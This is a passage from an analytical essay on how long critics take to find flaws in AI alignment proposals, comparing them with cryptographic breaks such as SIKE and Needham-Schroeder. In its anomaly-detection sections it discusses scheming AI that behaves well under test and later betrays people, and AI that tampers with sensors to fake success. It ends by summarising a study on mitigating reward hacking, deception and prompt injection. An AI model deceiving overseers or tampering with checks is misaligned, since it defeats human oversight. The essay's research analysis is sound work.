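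This requires a definition of "explanation". Nobody expects to prove much about a large network, so ARC wanted *heuristic explanations*, which predict behaviour from the network's structure but can change when someone points out something new. They rely on the *presumption of independence*, treating two things as unrelated until there is a reason to connect them.

Suppose the diamond sits on a pressure plate, and the camera and the plate each register it on 90% of nights. (ARC used the same two sensors, but the percentages are invented.) If the two sensors were unrelated, both would register it on 81% of nights. The model predicts that both will register it on 90%, so something must connect them. Adding the diamond to the explanation accounts for the difference, because it sets off both sensors when it is there and neither when it isn't. A thief who hacks both sensors also makes them agree,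 but the diamond isn't the cause, so this explanation doesn't cover that case.

*Formalizing the presumption of independence* (Christiano, Neyman and Xu, 2022) presented as its main open problem finding a general rule that accepts sound arguments of this kind and rejects spurious ones. It described a simple candidate that turned out to be inadequate. ARC acknowledged that it was therefore announcing its plan without a definition of the plan's central term.

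ARC also gave the first warning of a flaw. If nobody tried to steal the diamond in the training cases, a new defence against a thief is an unusual reason for the diamond to be safe, and might be flagged in the same way as tampering. ARC suggested looking for the point where the causes of the two sensor readings meet. The absence of a thief and a successful defence both affect the readings by keeping the diamond safe, whereas tampering doesn't. ARC mostly put this idea aside until it had a better account of explanations.

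### Matolcsi's obstacles

David Matolcsi worked on ARC's theory from October 2023 to January 2025 and left because he had become sceptical of it. He then published a list of obstacles, with ARC's support.

Matolcsi was most worried about facts that a model learns from its data and that have no further explanation inside the network. For example, GPT-2 follows "Barack" with "Obama" because the training text does. Anyone explaining the model has to accept this as a brute fact. But they can't do the same with "the model behaves well whenever we test it", because that is also true of a model that is waiting for a chance to misbehave. Matolcsi knew of no good way to separate the facts that can be accepted without explanation from those that can't.

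ARC hoped that an automatic search with limited compute would explain the important facts first. Matolcsi's counterexample was a model that has learned that apples fall and the Moon orbits the Earth, but not that gravity causes both. A search that favours deep explanations might use up its compute rediscovering Newton's theory and never reach the parts of the model that could hide deception.

Explanations that refer to goals raise a different problem. The easiest explanation for food in a shop is that competent staff want the shelves full. Similarly, the easiest explanation for a diamond on the vault's cameras is that a competent AI wants them to show one. This would be true of both an AI that guards the diamond and one that fakes the picture.

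Matolcsi extended ARC's own warning about anomaly detection. If a robber sends in a swarm of nanobots and the AI shoots them down with its own swarm, the diamond is safe, but not for the usual reason, so the method could raise a false alarm. He expected false alarms even when a robber brought a slightly unfamiliar drill, while his colleagues thought only something more outlandish would cause them. He also suspected that the method could miss real betrayal, because a scheming AI that behaves well in training to gain power, and later turns on people to gain power, has the same reason both times.

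ARC had a newer idea for telling tampering from honest defence. If the AI carries out only half of a plan to tamper with the cameras, one camera will show the diamond and another won't, but if it carries out half of an honest defence, the diamond is lost and the cameras still agree. Developers could delete parts of a plan and check whether the predicted images still match. Matolcsi thought this was clever, but it fails if the robber is also attacking the cameras. An honest AI would then be defending the cameras, so deleting half its plan would also make the images disagree, a problem for which ARC had no solution.

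Matolcsi put the chance that the full plan would work at about zero, while his colleagues usually said 10–20%. He did not demonstrate any of the obstacles he raised, and he presented most of them as questions without good answers. He found it hard to say whether he and his colleagues disagreed about false alarms, because there was no algorithm to assess.

### ARC's answer and later work

An ARC researcher replied that Matolcsi had described the plan and the common objections well. The researcher thought the best case for the work rested on a more limited goal: a theory of heuristic arguments good enough to apply convincingly to neural networks would probably be useful for something. After more discussion, the researcher agreed that no realistic use in alignment could avoid the problem of brute facts.

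Another defence was that ordinary training already determines which facts a network memorises and which it derives from others, so a search for explanations could copy those choices. Matolcsi answered that the search is harder than training because it must also expose scheming, even when doing so makes the explanation neither simpler nor better at predicting the model's behaviour.

ARC has since concentrated on estimation. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, one researcher's account on the ARC website, describes a conjecture called the *matching sampling principle*. The conjecture is that, for any type of network, some method can use a network's structure to estimate its average behaviour at least as well as running the network on random inputs would, when both methods are judged across random networks of that type.

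The account illustrates the difference by estimating what share of the whole numbers up to $2^{30}$, about a billion, have an even number of prime factors. Suppose someone checks 100 numbers and 60 of them do. Sampling gives an estimate of 60%. The presumption of independence starts at 50% and treats each number as unrelated to the others, so the 100 results move the estimate only to about 50.000001%. If the true share were 60%, ARC would expect a structural reason, and adding it to the argument would correct the estimate.

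This matters for safety because a deceptive model may behave perfectly on every input anyone tries. ARC hopes to estimate how often a model would cause a catastrophe without having seen it cause one. So far it has a method that beats sampling for a simple kind of network with random weights. Anomaly detection is mostly on hold, and according to the same account nobody has stated it as a well-defined mathematical conjecture.

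### Why the lags differ

| | Contrast-consistent search | Anomaly detection |
|---|---|---|
| Proposal | December 2022 | November 2022 |
| First warning | December 2022, by Huben | November 2022, by ARC |
| Demonstration | June 2023, by Levinstein and Herrmann | None by October 2026 |
| Attempted repair | July 2024 | None needed yet |
| People known to be looking | At least 20 | Perhaps 1 to 10 full-time |
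| What the finding needed | A model, a dataset and some algebra | A definition of "explanation" |

Runnable code explains part of the difference. Huben dropped the objection about normalisation because the method seemed to work, and the quickest way to check was to run it. Levinstein and Herrmann thanked two other researchers for code and datasets, and the Center for AI Safety for the use of its computers. But anyone who read the loss function in December 2022 could have proved the theorem that day without a computer, and it took a year to appear. ARC's post had also suggested experiments, such as detecting when a hidden trigger changes a network's output, but if a detector failed, ARC could say that a better one might succeed.

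CCS also had more readers than ARC's plan. Twenty named people either created CCS or published work on its weaknesses within about a year. Shallow Review's *Heuristic explanations*, an entry in a survey of AI safety research, estimates that between one and ten people work full-time on ARC's approach. More readers would probably not have helped ARC much, because the plan was so hard to understand. Soon after he joined, Matolcsi volunteered to write it up, but he put it off for over a year because he couldn't describe it in a way that sounded right to Christiano and Xu. By contrast, the first people to demonstrate the flaw in CCS were two outsiders who, in *Still no Lie Detector for LLMs*, describe themselves as philosophers and "not ML people".

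The missing definitions seem to matter most, because the theorem about CCS is about a formula and anomaly detection has no formula yet. In a July 2023 interview with Xu, Filan introduced the work on heuristic reasoning as a possible way to define anomalies mathematically. ARC's plan arguably isn't specific enough yet to count as an alignment proposal. The missing definitions also explain the lack of code, since nobody can program an anomaly detector without defining an anomaly.

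ARC's recent experience fits this explanation. Once it had stated the matching sampling principle, it could give different types of network to different academics, and its website calls this work "extremely parallelizable". The related problem of real-world data still requires too much background to hand out. *MAD Agenda*, which proposes work on anomaly detection outside ARC, plans a search for collaborators only after some progress on defining the problems. This is the order we would expect if understanding is sequential. But with so few people working on the definitions, it's hard to tell whether a larger group would have found them sooner.

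## Cryptography as a comparison: many attackers, many proposals

For most of the alignment proposals covered so far, fewer than thirty people are known to have looked for flaws. Cryptography gives a rough idea of what changes when many more people look, because cryptographers publish new schemes so that others will attack them.

### The NIST competition

A large enough quantum computer could break the public-key encryption now used on the internet. In December 2016 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) asked for replacements. It received 82 by the November 2017 deadline and accepted 69 into the first round, according to a Federal Register notice (2024). NIST posted the 69 schemes on 21 December 2017. In *Crypto horror stories*, Bernstein and Lange (2020) count 260 designers of these schemes. They also tracked how many schemes other cryptographers had attacked.

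| Date | Time since posting | Schemes attacked, out of 69 |
|---|---|---|
| End of 2017 | 10 days | 8 |
| End of 2018 | 12 months | 22 |
| End of 2019 | 24 months | 30 |

These figures include schemes that were merely less secure than their designers had claimed. In *Quantifying risks in cryptographic selection processes*, Bernstein (2023) more strictly counted a scheme as broken only if someone had publicly shown that its smallest version was easier to break than AES-128, a standard cipher. NIST estimated that finding an AES-128 key takes about $2^{143}$ basic computing operations. By this test, attackers had broken 21 schemes by the end of the first round in January 2019 and 12 more by November 2023, a total of 33, or 48%. Bernstein is a harsh critic of NIST, but NIST's own list of first-round breaks differs from his by only three schemes.

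Some early attacks broke schemes completely. One recovered the secret from Edon-K in less than a minute, and another could forge WalnutDSA signatures in under a second.

A few people did much of this work. Bernstein names about 35 people who found the first-round breaks, and four of them (Bernstein, Tanja Lange, Lorenz Panny and Ward Beullens) helped find nine of the 21. In the simple model of thin attention, every reader has the same chance $p$ of spotting a flaw, but in this competition $p$ evidently varied a lot. Eight readers might be more likely to find a flaw in a proposal than eighty if the eight include someone like Beullens.

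The rate of breaks also dropped sharply. Attackers broke 30% of the schemes in the first 13 months, then a quarter of the 48 survivors over the next 57 months, or about 6% a year. Bernstein cites a similar first-year estimate, about a third, from the earlier competition that chose AES. Heavy attention seems to expose the easy flaws quickly and leave others that take years to find. Bernstein tested the hopeful assumption that at least 90% of the schemes that survive a round of review are secure, which rests on the idea that attacks don't take long to develop.

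The pace of breaks fell even for schemes that were still in the competition, so attackers losing interest in the schemes that NIST dropped may not fully explain the slowdown. NIST (2019) announced 26 candidates for the second round, some of them mergers, and Bernstein counts 28 of the original schemes among them. Attackers later broke ten of those 28, or about 9% a year.

They broke only two of the 20 unbroken schemes that NIST had dropped. If the breaks were independent, a random choice of 28 schemes would have less than a 1% chance of doing as badly as NIST's. But the ten breaks came from only six discoveries, because one paper broke four related schemes and another broke two. Bernstein suggests that NIST may have favoured fast schemes that were less secure, or that its choices attracted more attackers. In the second case, some of the dropped schemes would look sound only because fewer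 people are trying to break them.

### Rainbow

Rainbow is a signature scheme, which lets the holder of a secret key sign a file so that anyone can check who signed it. It was one of the last three signature schemes in the competition when Beullens, an IBM researcher, published an attack on it in February 2022, according to SoS-VO's *Post-quantum Encryption Contender Is Taken Out by Single-Core PC and 1 Hour*. His paper, *Breaking Rainbow Takes a Weekend on a Laptop* (2022), reports that recovering a secret key at the lowest security level takes 53 hours on average.

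Rainbow had survived about 50 months in the competition, and the design is older than that. Earlier attacks existed but were slower. Beullens was already an experienced attacker, having helped break three other schemes in the first round. Rainbow's survival shows that a flaw can go unfound for years even when capable, motivated people are looking for it.

### SIKE and a theorem from 1997

SIKE lets two people agree on a secret key over a public line. It uses a method called SIDH, which David Jao and Luca De Feo introduced in 2011.

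An *elliptic curve* is a curve with a rule for adding two of its points to get a third. An *isogeny* is a map from one such curve to another that respects this rule. Alice and Bob each apply their own secret isogeny to a public curve and publish the resulting curve. An eavesdropper sees the starting and resulting curves but not the isogenies between them. According to Castryck and Decru's 2023 conference talk, the number of steps in the best general attack grows with the fourth root of a large prime. For the smallest version of SIKE in NIST's fourth round, that is more than $10^{32}$ steps.

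To end up with the same key, Alice and Bob must each also publish where their secret isogeny sends certain agreed points. Cryptographers knew that these extra points might help an attacker, and had used them to break versions of SIDH with unbalanced settings. Those attacks were a first warning, but they didn't work on the settings SIKE used.

Twenty-five days after NIST advanced SIKE to its fourth round, Wouter Castryck and Thomas Decru of KU Leuven in Belgium posted an attack that broke it. *Implementing the Castryck-Decru SIDH Key Recovery Attack in SageMath* (Pope, 2022) gives the date as 30 July 2022. Castryck and Decru's attack, described in *An Efficient Key Recovery Attack on SIDH*, broke the smallest version in about an hour on a single processor core. Other researchers soon improved the attack, and one pair recovered a key for the largest version in 11 seconds.

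The attack relies on a "glue-and-split" theorem by Ernst Kani. Mathematicians can glue two elliptic curves into a two-dimensional object, and there are maps between such objects too. A long chain of these maps almost never ends at an object that splits back into two curves, and Kani's theorem states exactly when it does.

Castryck and Decru guess a small part of Bob's secret isogeny, use his published points to build a chain of maps based on the guess, and check whether the object at the end splits. It splits if the guess is right and almost certainly doesn't if the guess is wrong, so once it splits, they can move on to the next part.

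This is like a combination lock that clicks whenever a digit is right. Suppose the lock has 100 digits (an illustrative length), each with three possible values. There are about $5 \times 10^{47}$ combinations, but a thief who can test one digit at a time needs at most 300 tries.

### Missing knowledge or missing contact

Kani published his theorem in 1997, and the additional tools the attack uses date from 2000, according to Tom's Hardware (*Single-Core PC Breaks Post-Quantum Encryption Candidate Algorithm in One Hour*). The main mathematics was in print more than ten years before SIDH. Jao called the approach "really unexpected" and, according to Tom's Hardware, linked the surprise to cryptographers' incomplete knowledge of pure mathematics. Dustin Moody, one of the leaders of NIST's project, told Quanta Magazine that the attack "came out of the blue" (*‘Post-Quantum’ Cryptography Scheme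 Is Cracked on a Laptop*).

The main obstacle was probably a lack of contact between specialists in different fields. It took a separate insight to see that Kani's theorem applied to Bob's published points, and the partial attacks may have helped by drawing attention to those points. But someone who knew both cryptography and the geometry of surfaces could have had this insight in 2011. A few specialists in that geometry might have shortened the eleven years much more than another hundred cryptographers with the usual training. Chelsea Voss gave the debate team the same kind of help on a smaller scale with a suggestion from complexity theory.

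A second team found an attack independently, but the two discoveries may owe more to one group of people talking to each other than to progress across the field. According to a footnote in *A Direct Key Recovery Attack on SIDH*, Luciano Maino, who was on the second team, had been working with Castryck and Decru on a loosely related project that used similar ideas.

SIKE's long survival had also become an argument in its favour. *The case for SIKE: a decade of the supersingular isogeny problem*, cited in Asecuritysite's *The Castryck-Decru Attack on SIDH* (2022), came out in 2021, the year before the attack.

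### A flaw that needed no new mathematics

The Needham-Schroeder public-key protocol, published in 1978, lets two people on a network, Alice and Bob, confirm each other's identity. Alice encrypts a random number and her name so that only Bob can read them. Bob sends back her number with a random number of his own, encrypted for Alice. She returns Bob's number, encrypted for him. Each seems to have proof that they are talking to the other, because nobody else could have read the numbers.

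Gavin Lowe of Oxford published an attack in 1995. Suppose Alice starts a session with Ivan, who is dishonest. Ivan decrypts her number, encrypts it for Bob and sends it to him under Alice's name. Bob answers with both numbers, encrypted for Alice. Ivan can't read this answer, so he forwards it to Alice. She thinks it is Ivan's reply, so she decrypts it and sends Bob's number to Ivan. He sends the number to Bob, who now believes he is talking to Alice.

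The repair is to include Bob's name in his encrypted answer. Alice would then see that the message Ivan forwarded came from someone else.

The attack takes six messages and no advanced mathematics, but it took 17 years to find. During that time Roger Needham, one of the protocol's designers, published a proof with Michael Burrows and Martín Abadi that the protocol was correct. Meadows explained in *Analyzing the Needham-Schroeder Public Key Protocol* that their proof assumed participants don't give away secrets. Ivan is a participant and gives away Alice's number, so the proof didn't cover him. More readers would have missed the attack too if they had accepted the same assumption.

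Lowe's *Breaking and Fixing the Needham-Schroeder Public-Key Protocol Using FDR* describes how a program can search for such attacks. Lowe wrote out the protocol in a formal notation, along with an intruder who can intercept messages, read any that are encrypted for him, replay the others and send false ones. He had the program, FDR, check that Bob accepts a session with Alice only if she has tried to start one with him. FDR searched the possible sequences of events in a system with only one Alice, one Bob and one intruder, and found one that broke this rule.

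FDR found no attack on the repaired protocol. But it had checked only a small system, so Lowe proved by hand that any attack on a larger system would imply an attack on the small one. According to *Formal Models and Techniques for Analyzing Security Protocols* (2017), no program can determine for every protocol whether it is secure when the number of sessions is unlimited. Useful tools exist, but they sometimes run forever without giving an answer.

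The program also depended on what Lowe told it. Meadows used a different tool, which reproduced his attack and found others, including one in which Alice mistakes a random number for somebody's name. Lowe had assumed that nobody would confuse the two. An automated checker can make up for a lack of patient readers, but a person has to choose the assumptions and write them in a form the program can use. (An AI system that reads ordinary prose might need less of this preparation.)

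### What the alignment cases lacked

Cryptographers can attack schemes this quickly partly because they agree on what counts as a failure. Beullens could settle the argument about Rainbow's lowest security level by producing a secret key. It also helped that the test took only a laptop and a weekend. Attackers have something to gain, too. A successful attack makes a good conference paper, and Castryck and Decru were eligible for a $50,000 reward from Microsoft, according to Packet Storm's *Post Quantum Encryption Contender Is Taken Out By Single Core PC*.

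| Alignment proposal | Exact definition of failure | Cheap test | Known reward for finding a flaw |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utility indifference | Only once the 2014 paper listed requirements | Yes, algebra | None |
| Off-switch game | Yes, within the game | Yes, arithmetic | MIRI funded Carey's work |
| Attainable utility preservation | No, although the penalty was exact | Yes, small gridworlds | None |
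| Debate | Partly | No, months of human debates | Prizes considered |
| ELK strategies | Yes, in an imagined worst case | Yes, thought experiments | Mainly for new proposals |
| Contrast-consistent search | Yes, wrong answers to questions with known answers | Yes, public code | None |
| Anomaly detection | No | No | None |

Almost none of the proposals came with a reward for attackers. But critics demonstrated the main flaw in contrast-consistent search within seven months without any known reward, so a clear definition and a test that is easy to run may matter more than money. Debate and anomaly detection lacked such a test, which is harder to fix than a missing reward. A cryptographer can attack the actual scheme that NIST might standardise, whereas experiments on debate have had to use stand-ins for the systems it is meant for.

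## Thin attention or sequential understanding: the cases compared

Critics took between zero and almost five years to demonstrate flaws in the alignment proposals covered so far. The last two rows of the table cover cryptographic schemes, included because the record shows exactly what the attacks on them required.

| Proposal | First warning | Demonstration | Lag in months | Found by | Known to be looking | What the finding needed |
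|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Utility indifference, 2010 | 2010, in the proposal | October 2014 | 45–58 | Soares, Fallenstein, Yudkowsky and Armstrong | At least 6 | Algebra and a list of requirements |
| Off-switch game, November 2016 | May 2017, by three of the proposers | August 2017 | 9 | Carey | At least 8 | Arithmetic |
| Debate, May 2018 | May 2018, in the proposal | December 2020 | 31 | Barnes and Christiano | 28 | Months of debates between people |
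| Attainable utility preservation, September 2018 | September 2018, by Armstrong | February 2020 | 17 | Armstrong | At least 14 | The penalty formula and a gridworld |
| Nine ELK strategies, December 2021 | With the proposal | With the proposal | 0 | Christiano, Cotra and Xu | At least 3 | Thought experiments |
| ELK contest entries, early 2022 | Not recorded | By March 2022 | About 2 at most | ARC | Unknown | Mostly counterexamples ARC already had |
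| Anomaly detection, November 2022 | November 2022, by ARC | **Open** | 47 so far | Nobody yet | Perhaps 1 to 10 full-time | A definition of "explanation" |
| Contrast-consistent search, December 2022 | December 2022, by Huben | June 2023 | Under 7 | Levinstein and Herrmann | At least 20 | A model, a dataset and some algebra |
| Agents with incomplete preferences, July 2023 | July 2023, by Thornley | **Open** | 39 so far | Nobody yet | Unknown | Unknown |
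| Prover-estimator debate (the error in its theorem), June 2025 | None known | July 2026 | 13 | Chen, Li and Xun | At least 14 | Careful reading |
| SIDH, 2011 | Attacks on unbalanced settings | July 2022 | 127–139 | Castryck and Decru | Unknown | A theorem from 1997 and tools from 2000 |
| Needham-Schroeder protocol, 1978 | None known | 1995 | About 204 | Lowe | Unknown | The thought that a participant might be dishonest |

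### One test for every case

If a competent reader who started attacking a proposal on the day it appeared, using only ideas and tools that already existed, could have demonstrated the flaw, then too little attention caused the delay. Otherwise, a new idea or tool had to come first.

A reader in 2010 could have found the flaw in utility indifference with conditional expectations and a few lines of algebra. Finding the flaw in the off-switch game took even less mathematics. The theorem about contrast-consistent search follows from the method's loss function, and the experiments required only a model and some factual sentences. The mistake in the prover-estimator theorem was visible in the text for thirteen months.

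Attainable utility preservation is nearly as clear a case. Armstrong's comparison of several versions of the penalty depended on later work, but a commenter described the essential trick in 2018, and that trick was enough to undermine the claim that the penalty limits an agent's power.

Debate is a mixed case. The gap in its theorem was visible from the start, but researchers had to run debates and fix the rules before they could show that obfuscated arguments work in plain-English debates.

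Anomaly detection fails the test because nobody can refute a method whose central term is undefined. The test doesn't apply to Thornley's agents, since it covers only flaws that someone has found. The nine ELK strategies involve no delay that needs explaining.

That leaves six flaws that took more than about two months to demonstrate. For five of them, everything needed for the demonstration existed at the start. This is weaker evidence for thin attention than it looks, because the test favors that explanation in two ways.

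One limitation of the test is that it checks whether the pieces existed, not whether anyone was likely to put them together. SIDH passes easily, but it took 11 years to break because hardly anyone knew both the old theorem and the cryptography. So "attention was the limit" can mean either that too few people were looking or that the people looking didn't have the right knowledge.

The other reason is that people can't find some flaws until someone develops the concept needed to see them, so a list of known flaws will contain too few of this kind. Anomaly detection could have such a flaw now, and so could the safety layer that Holtman proposed in 2019.

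### Flaws that people suspected but had not tested

For seven of the ten alignment entries in the table, someone published a warning in the proposal itself or within weeks, so nearly all of the lag came after the warning. Neither thin attention nor sequential understanding explains this very well. People had looked, and they had at least a rough version of the concept they needed, but they didn't know whether the flaw mattered.

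Debate is the clearest example. The original paper listed hidden flaws as one of ten worries, and Barnes and Christiano's contribution was to judge how serious that worry was. Carey did something similar for the off-switch game by quantifying a danger that the Berkeley group had already described.

More money affects a shortage of tests differently from a shortage of readers. Suppose there are ten worries to check and each takes a team six months. One team would need five years to check them all, but ten teams could do it in six months, since no check depends on another. A single check may be hard to divide among teams, though, as with the debate team's repeated rounds of play and rule changes.

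Researchers can also leave easy tests undone. After Huben's warning about contrast-consistent search, anyone could have run the public code on sentences with and without the word "not", but nobody published such a test for six months.

### How many people there were to look

When OpenAI introduced GPT-1 in June 2018, a month after the debate proposal, about 100 researchers worked full-time on catastrophic risks from AI, according to Transformer's *Can we ever trust AI to watch over itself?*. By 2025 there were six times as many.

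A forum post, *AI safety field growth analysis 2025* (2025), reaches a similar figure by adding up the staff of 68 active organisations. It estimates that technical AI safety had the equivalent of 300 full-time workers in 2022 and about 600 in September 2025. The curve fitted to its data grows by 21% a year, doubling roughly every three and a half years.

The two write-ups on debate name 28 people. That is more than a quarter of the size of the 2018 field, though some of them probably weren't full-time safety researchers. At least fourteen people worked on Turner's impact measure or gave feedback on it. It would have been hard to find many more qualified readers for these proposals without taking them from other work or training new ones.

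The field has since grown sixfold, but the known audience for a single proposal hasn't. It was at least 20 for contrast-consistent search and 14 for prover-estimator debate. (These counts miss everyone who read a proposal and said nothing, so they are weak evidence of a trend.)

Most of the growth was in other areas. The largest categories in *AI safety field growth analysis 2025* are mixed empirical work, the safety of language models, and interpretability, which studies how networks work inside. The groups still active in 2025 that it lists under theory or agent foundations (the mathematical study of goal-directed systems) have 12 full-time workers, or 2% of the total, and four of those workers are at ARC. The true number must be higher, because theorists inside larger organisations are counted under other headings. Irving's institute, for example, is listed as 50 people working on evaluations.

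The total is rough too. A commenter who works on technical safety at a university expected it to be a serious undercount, because many academics do safety research without calling it that. The post's author agreed that the figure really measures staff at safety organisations. The list also double-counts Apart Research, with 10 people in one entry and 40 in the other.

The number of safety staff depends heavily on how safety work is defined. Mint's *Do AI companies care about safety as much as they claim to?*, by a Bloomberg columnist, reports a 2026 count by the business intelligence firm Glass.ai, which found 373 people working full-time on safety at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI, about 3% of their staff. Three of the companies said the estimate was too low but wouldn't give their own. Glass.ai counted 119 people at Anthropic, where the 2025 forum post counted 40. Growth can't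 explain much of that gap. Glass.ai also included people who keep systems secure or protect users' mental health, few of whom would be able to judge a debate protocol.

The forum post *PSA* asks more narrowly how many people are trying directly to align AI systems far more capable than humans. Its two authors could name only ARC, a newly announced group called Sequent, parts of Google DeepMind, and some scattered academics and independent researchers. A reply put the number doing "direct alignment work" at a few hundred, but it included people who work on current models, arguing that much of what they learn will carry over. The narrower count seems more relevant to finding flaws in the proposals covered here, because most of them were meant for systems that didn't exist at the time.

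Surveys of the field also contain mistakes. A commenter on *Shallow review of technical AI safety 2025* reported that one entry linked to a critique that didn't exist and gave three of the commenter's projects titles that a language model seemed to have invented. Any of these headcounts could plausibly be off by a factor of two.

### Attempts to organise reviews

Several people have tried to direct more attention to individual proposals. In *Reviews for the Alignment Forum*, Shimi, Collman and Perret set out to review posts on that site, where much alignment research first appears, to see what peer review for the field might look like.

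Others doubted that it would work. One commenter on *Review AI alignment posts to help figure out how to make a proper AI Alignment review* argued that reviewers would have to be better thinkers than the authors, and thought this unlikely. Another wasn't convinced that in-depth reviews were worth leading researchers' time, when they had already argued at length about the most popular posts. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of the post predicted that reviewers wouldn't engage well with details, partly because typical commenters don't know enough machine learning to judge a technical paper.

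The cases give some reason to be more hopeful. Levinstein and Herrmann, who demonstrated the flaw in contrast-consistent search, were philosophers with no background in machine learning. Two forum readers also came very close to finding flaws, when one put the lottery ticket example to Armstrong and another put the helper trick to Turner. They engaged with the details but had no duty to come back with a changed example. A reviewer who has to approve a paper before it appears has more reason to keep asking.

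A new journal is meant to supply this kind of reviewer. According to *An alignment journal: coming soon*, there is too little peer review because individual reviewers gain so little from it. *An alignment journal: features and policies* describes forum feedback as fast but very uneven, often "lacking deep expert review for anything but the very most popular work". According to *The alignment journal: organization, personnel and scope*, Jess Riedel and Dan MacKinlay are running the launch as managing editors, and a board of senior editors will decide what to accept.

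Researchers often complain that peer review is slow, and one commenter wrote that existing venues consider a four-month wait good. Four months is still shorter than the lags of 9 to 58 months in these cases. A careful reviewer might well have caught the error in the prover-estimator theorem, or asked Armstrong what his agent would do about a worn-out shutdown mechanism. But no reviewer of the debate proposal would have spent months staging debates, so journal review would probably have helped little in that case.

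### Do alignment researchers stack?

More reviewers help only if their efforts combine. In 2023 Soares argued that alignment researchers don't seem to "stack", meaning that a team four times as large wouldn't finish in about a quarter of the time. He thought each strong newcomer pursues a new direction and doesn't speed up the others. If he's right, sixfold growth in the field may have done little to speed up any one line of research.

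One objection is that very little current alignment work is serial. On this view, a lot of conceptual research is confused because it has no real systems to learn from, and experiments would help more than years of solitary thought. One reply was that this criticism applies to the work people happen to do and doesn't show what the problem needs. A lead researcher's intuitions are also hard to pass on, which makes good conceptual work hard to divide among several people.

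The commenters under *PSA* had much the same argument about the history of science. One claimed that new sciences usually grow out of trial and error, with theory coming later. Another cited general relativity as a counterexample. Einstein had its starting idea in 1907 and its equations in 1915, and in 1916 he used it to predict gravitational waves, which nobody detected until 2015. The first commenter's best example was nuclear engineering, where designers needed measurements that nobody could derive from first principles. But physicists understood chain reactions well before they built a working reactor. Like the debate and anomaly-detection cases, these examples suggest that either theory or measurement can be the slow part.

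Another explanation for the pattern is culture. A commenter argued that people on alignment forums enjoy reinventing ideas and earn more approval for doing so, while academics have to build on earlier work to get published. The commenter thought the field would have understood agents years sooner if it had built on the neuroscientist Karl Friston's work. If incentives are the cause, researchers could build on each other's work but choose not to, and a journal might change that.

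The pattern could also be an effect of small numbers. One commenter guessed from experience in academia that two competent researchers have between a 1 in 200 and a 1 in 1,000 chance of sharing an approach and working well together. At those odds, ten newcomers, who form 45 pairs, would produce at most about 0.2 good matches on average. A hundred people form 4,950 pairs and would produce about 5 to 25 matches, if they can find each other. A field could therefore seem never to stack with ten people but begin to stack with a hundred.

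Even researchers who never help each other may be worth adding, because each is another chance of success. A commenter proposed founding a hundred or even a thousand small teams, each with a mathematician, a programmer, a theorist and a good manager, on the assumption that 1% would succeed. With a hundred independent teams, the chance of at least one success is $1 - 0.99^{100}$, or 63%, and with a thousand it is almost certain. Adding teams doesn't shorten any team's work, but it could still produce an answer sooner, because it makes it more likely that one of them takes a shorter route.

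Soares was describing people who try to solve the whole problem. Critics seem better able to build on other people's work. Carey criticized the off-switch game using a list of requirements written by other people. Armstrong tested versions of the impact penalty that Krakovna and her colleagues had helped to develop, and Chen, Li and Xun repaired a theorem by three other authors. A critic can use someone else's definitions and look for one case where they fail, which requires much less shared vision than designing a safe system.

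### What more readers could save

Suppose that 12 of the 31 months between the debate proposal and the obfuscated arguments problem were serial, and that the other 19 depended on how many people were looking. **This split is hypothetical**, since nobody knows the real one. With $n$ people looking instead of 28, the expected lag in months is

$$12 + 19 \times \frac{28}{n}.$$

| People looking | Expected lag in months |
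|---|---|
| 28 | 31 |
| 56 | 21.5 |
| 112 | 16.8 |
| 560 | 13.0 |

Doubling the number of readers saves nine and a half months, and doubling it again saves less than five. Going from 112 people to 560, almost everyone in technical AI safety in 2025, saves less than four months. If none of the 31 months had been serial, 560 people would have needed only about six weeks. The formula assumes that each new reader is as useful as the existing ones and notices different things, so the real savings would be smaller.

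Starting earlier could have saved as much time as adding people. At least 14 months passed between the debate proposal and the first physics debates. If the team had started them immediately, it might have saved most of that time with the same 28 people. In the example, having four times as many people saves about the same amount.

### How far a few cases can go

Five of the six delayed flaws passed the prerequisites test. If those six were an independent random sample of flaws in alignment proposals, a standard 95% confidence interval for the true share would run from 36% to nearly 100%. It is therefore still possible that most flaws can't be found until something new comes along.

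The cases are all well-known proposals whose critics left a dated record, so they aren't a random sample. They also aren't independent, because a few people were involved in several of them. Armstrong proposed one of the schemes and helped find the flaws in two. Christiano worked on debate, ELK and anomaly detection. A different small group with other habits of thought might have produced a very different table.

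The open cases alone could change the result. If anomaly detection, Thornley's agents and Holtman's safety layer each turn out to have a flaw that depends on a concept nobody has yet, the share falls from five in six to five in nine.

The cases are better at refuting general claims than at supporting them. Utility indifference refutes the idea that experts would soon notice any flaw simple enough to show with school algebra. Debate shows that 28 people can be looking for flaws and still need many months of experiments. Neither case gives a rate. To estimate one, somebody would have to follow every proposal from a given year, including the obscure ones, for a decade. They would also have to record at the start which ideas and experiments were available, because in hindsight almost any idea or experiment seems to have been available.

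## Whether AI researchers can find flaws sooner

If an AI system can review alignment proposals, its developer could run a thousand copies of it, and each copy might think faster than a person. More copies help only with work that can be divided among them. Faster thinking can also shorten serial research, in which each step depends on the result of the one before.

### Copies and speed

A hypothetical example shows how much this matters. It splits debate's 31 months into 12 serial months and 19 that depended on how many people were looking for flaws. The table assumes that AI reviewers are as capable as the original 28 people and notice different things.

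| Reviewers | Expected lag in months |
|---|---|
| 28 at human speed | 31 |
| 280 at human speed | 13.9 |
| 28 thinking ten times as fast | 3.1 |
| 28 thinking ten times as fast, if six serial months are experiments that nobody can hurry | 8.5 |
| 280 thinking ten times as fast, with the same experiments | 6.8 |

Once experiments set the pace, extra speed gains little. Even infinitely fast reviewers would need six months in the last two rows.

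The slow experiments on debate were games between people, and AI debaters probably can't replace those players yet. Irving told 80,000 Hours that when models debate each other, their accuracy decays after a couple of turns, whereas people can debate for hours and make dozens or hundreds of points. A fast AI theorist might have described obfuscated arguments in 2018, but would still have needed those games to find out whether such arguments win in practice.

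### Ten failures with a score

The best evidence on what AI researchers can do comes from an August 2026 Anthropic study, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*. Chen, Wen and Kirchner asked agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 to correct ten known kinds of bad behaviour in open models with roughly two to seven billion parameters.

Five agents worked in parallel on each failure for up to 48 hours. Each agent read a survey of earlier methods, proposed a new one and submitted its code to a monitor. If the monitor approved, the agent trained the target model for about half an hour, received a score and posted the result on a forum that all five could read.

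| Failure | What the model does wrong | Share of safety gap closed |
|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | Exploits a stand-in for the user's goal | 96% |
| Deception | States what it privately knows is false | 82% |
| Prompt injection | Obeys instructions hidden in the data it processes | 79% |
| Jailbreaks | Complies with a disguised harmful request | 67% |
| Social bias | Lets a person's demographic group shape its answer | 60% |
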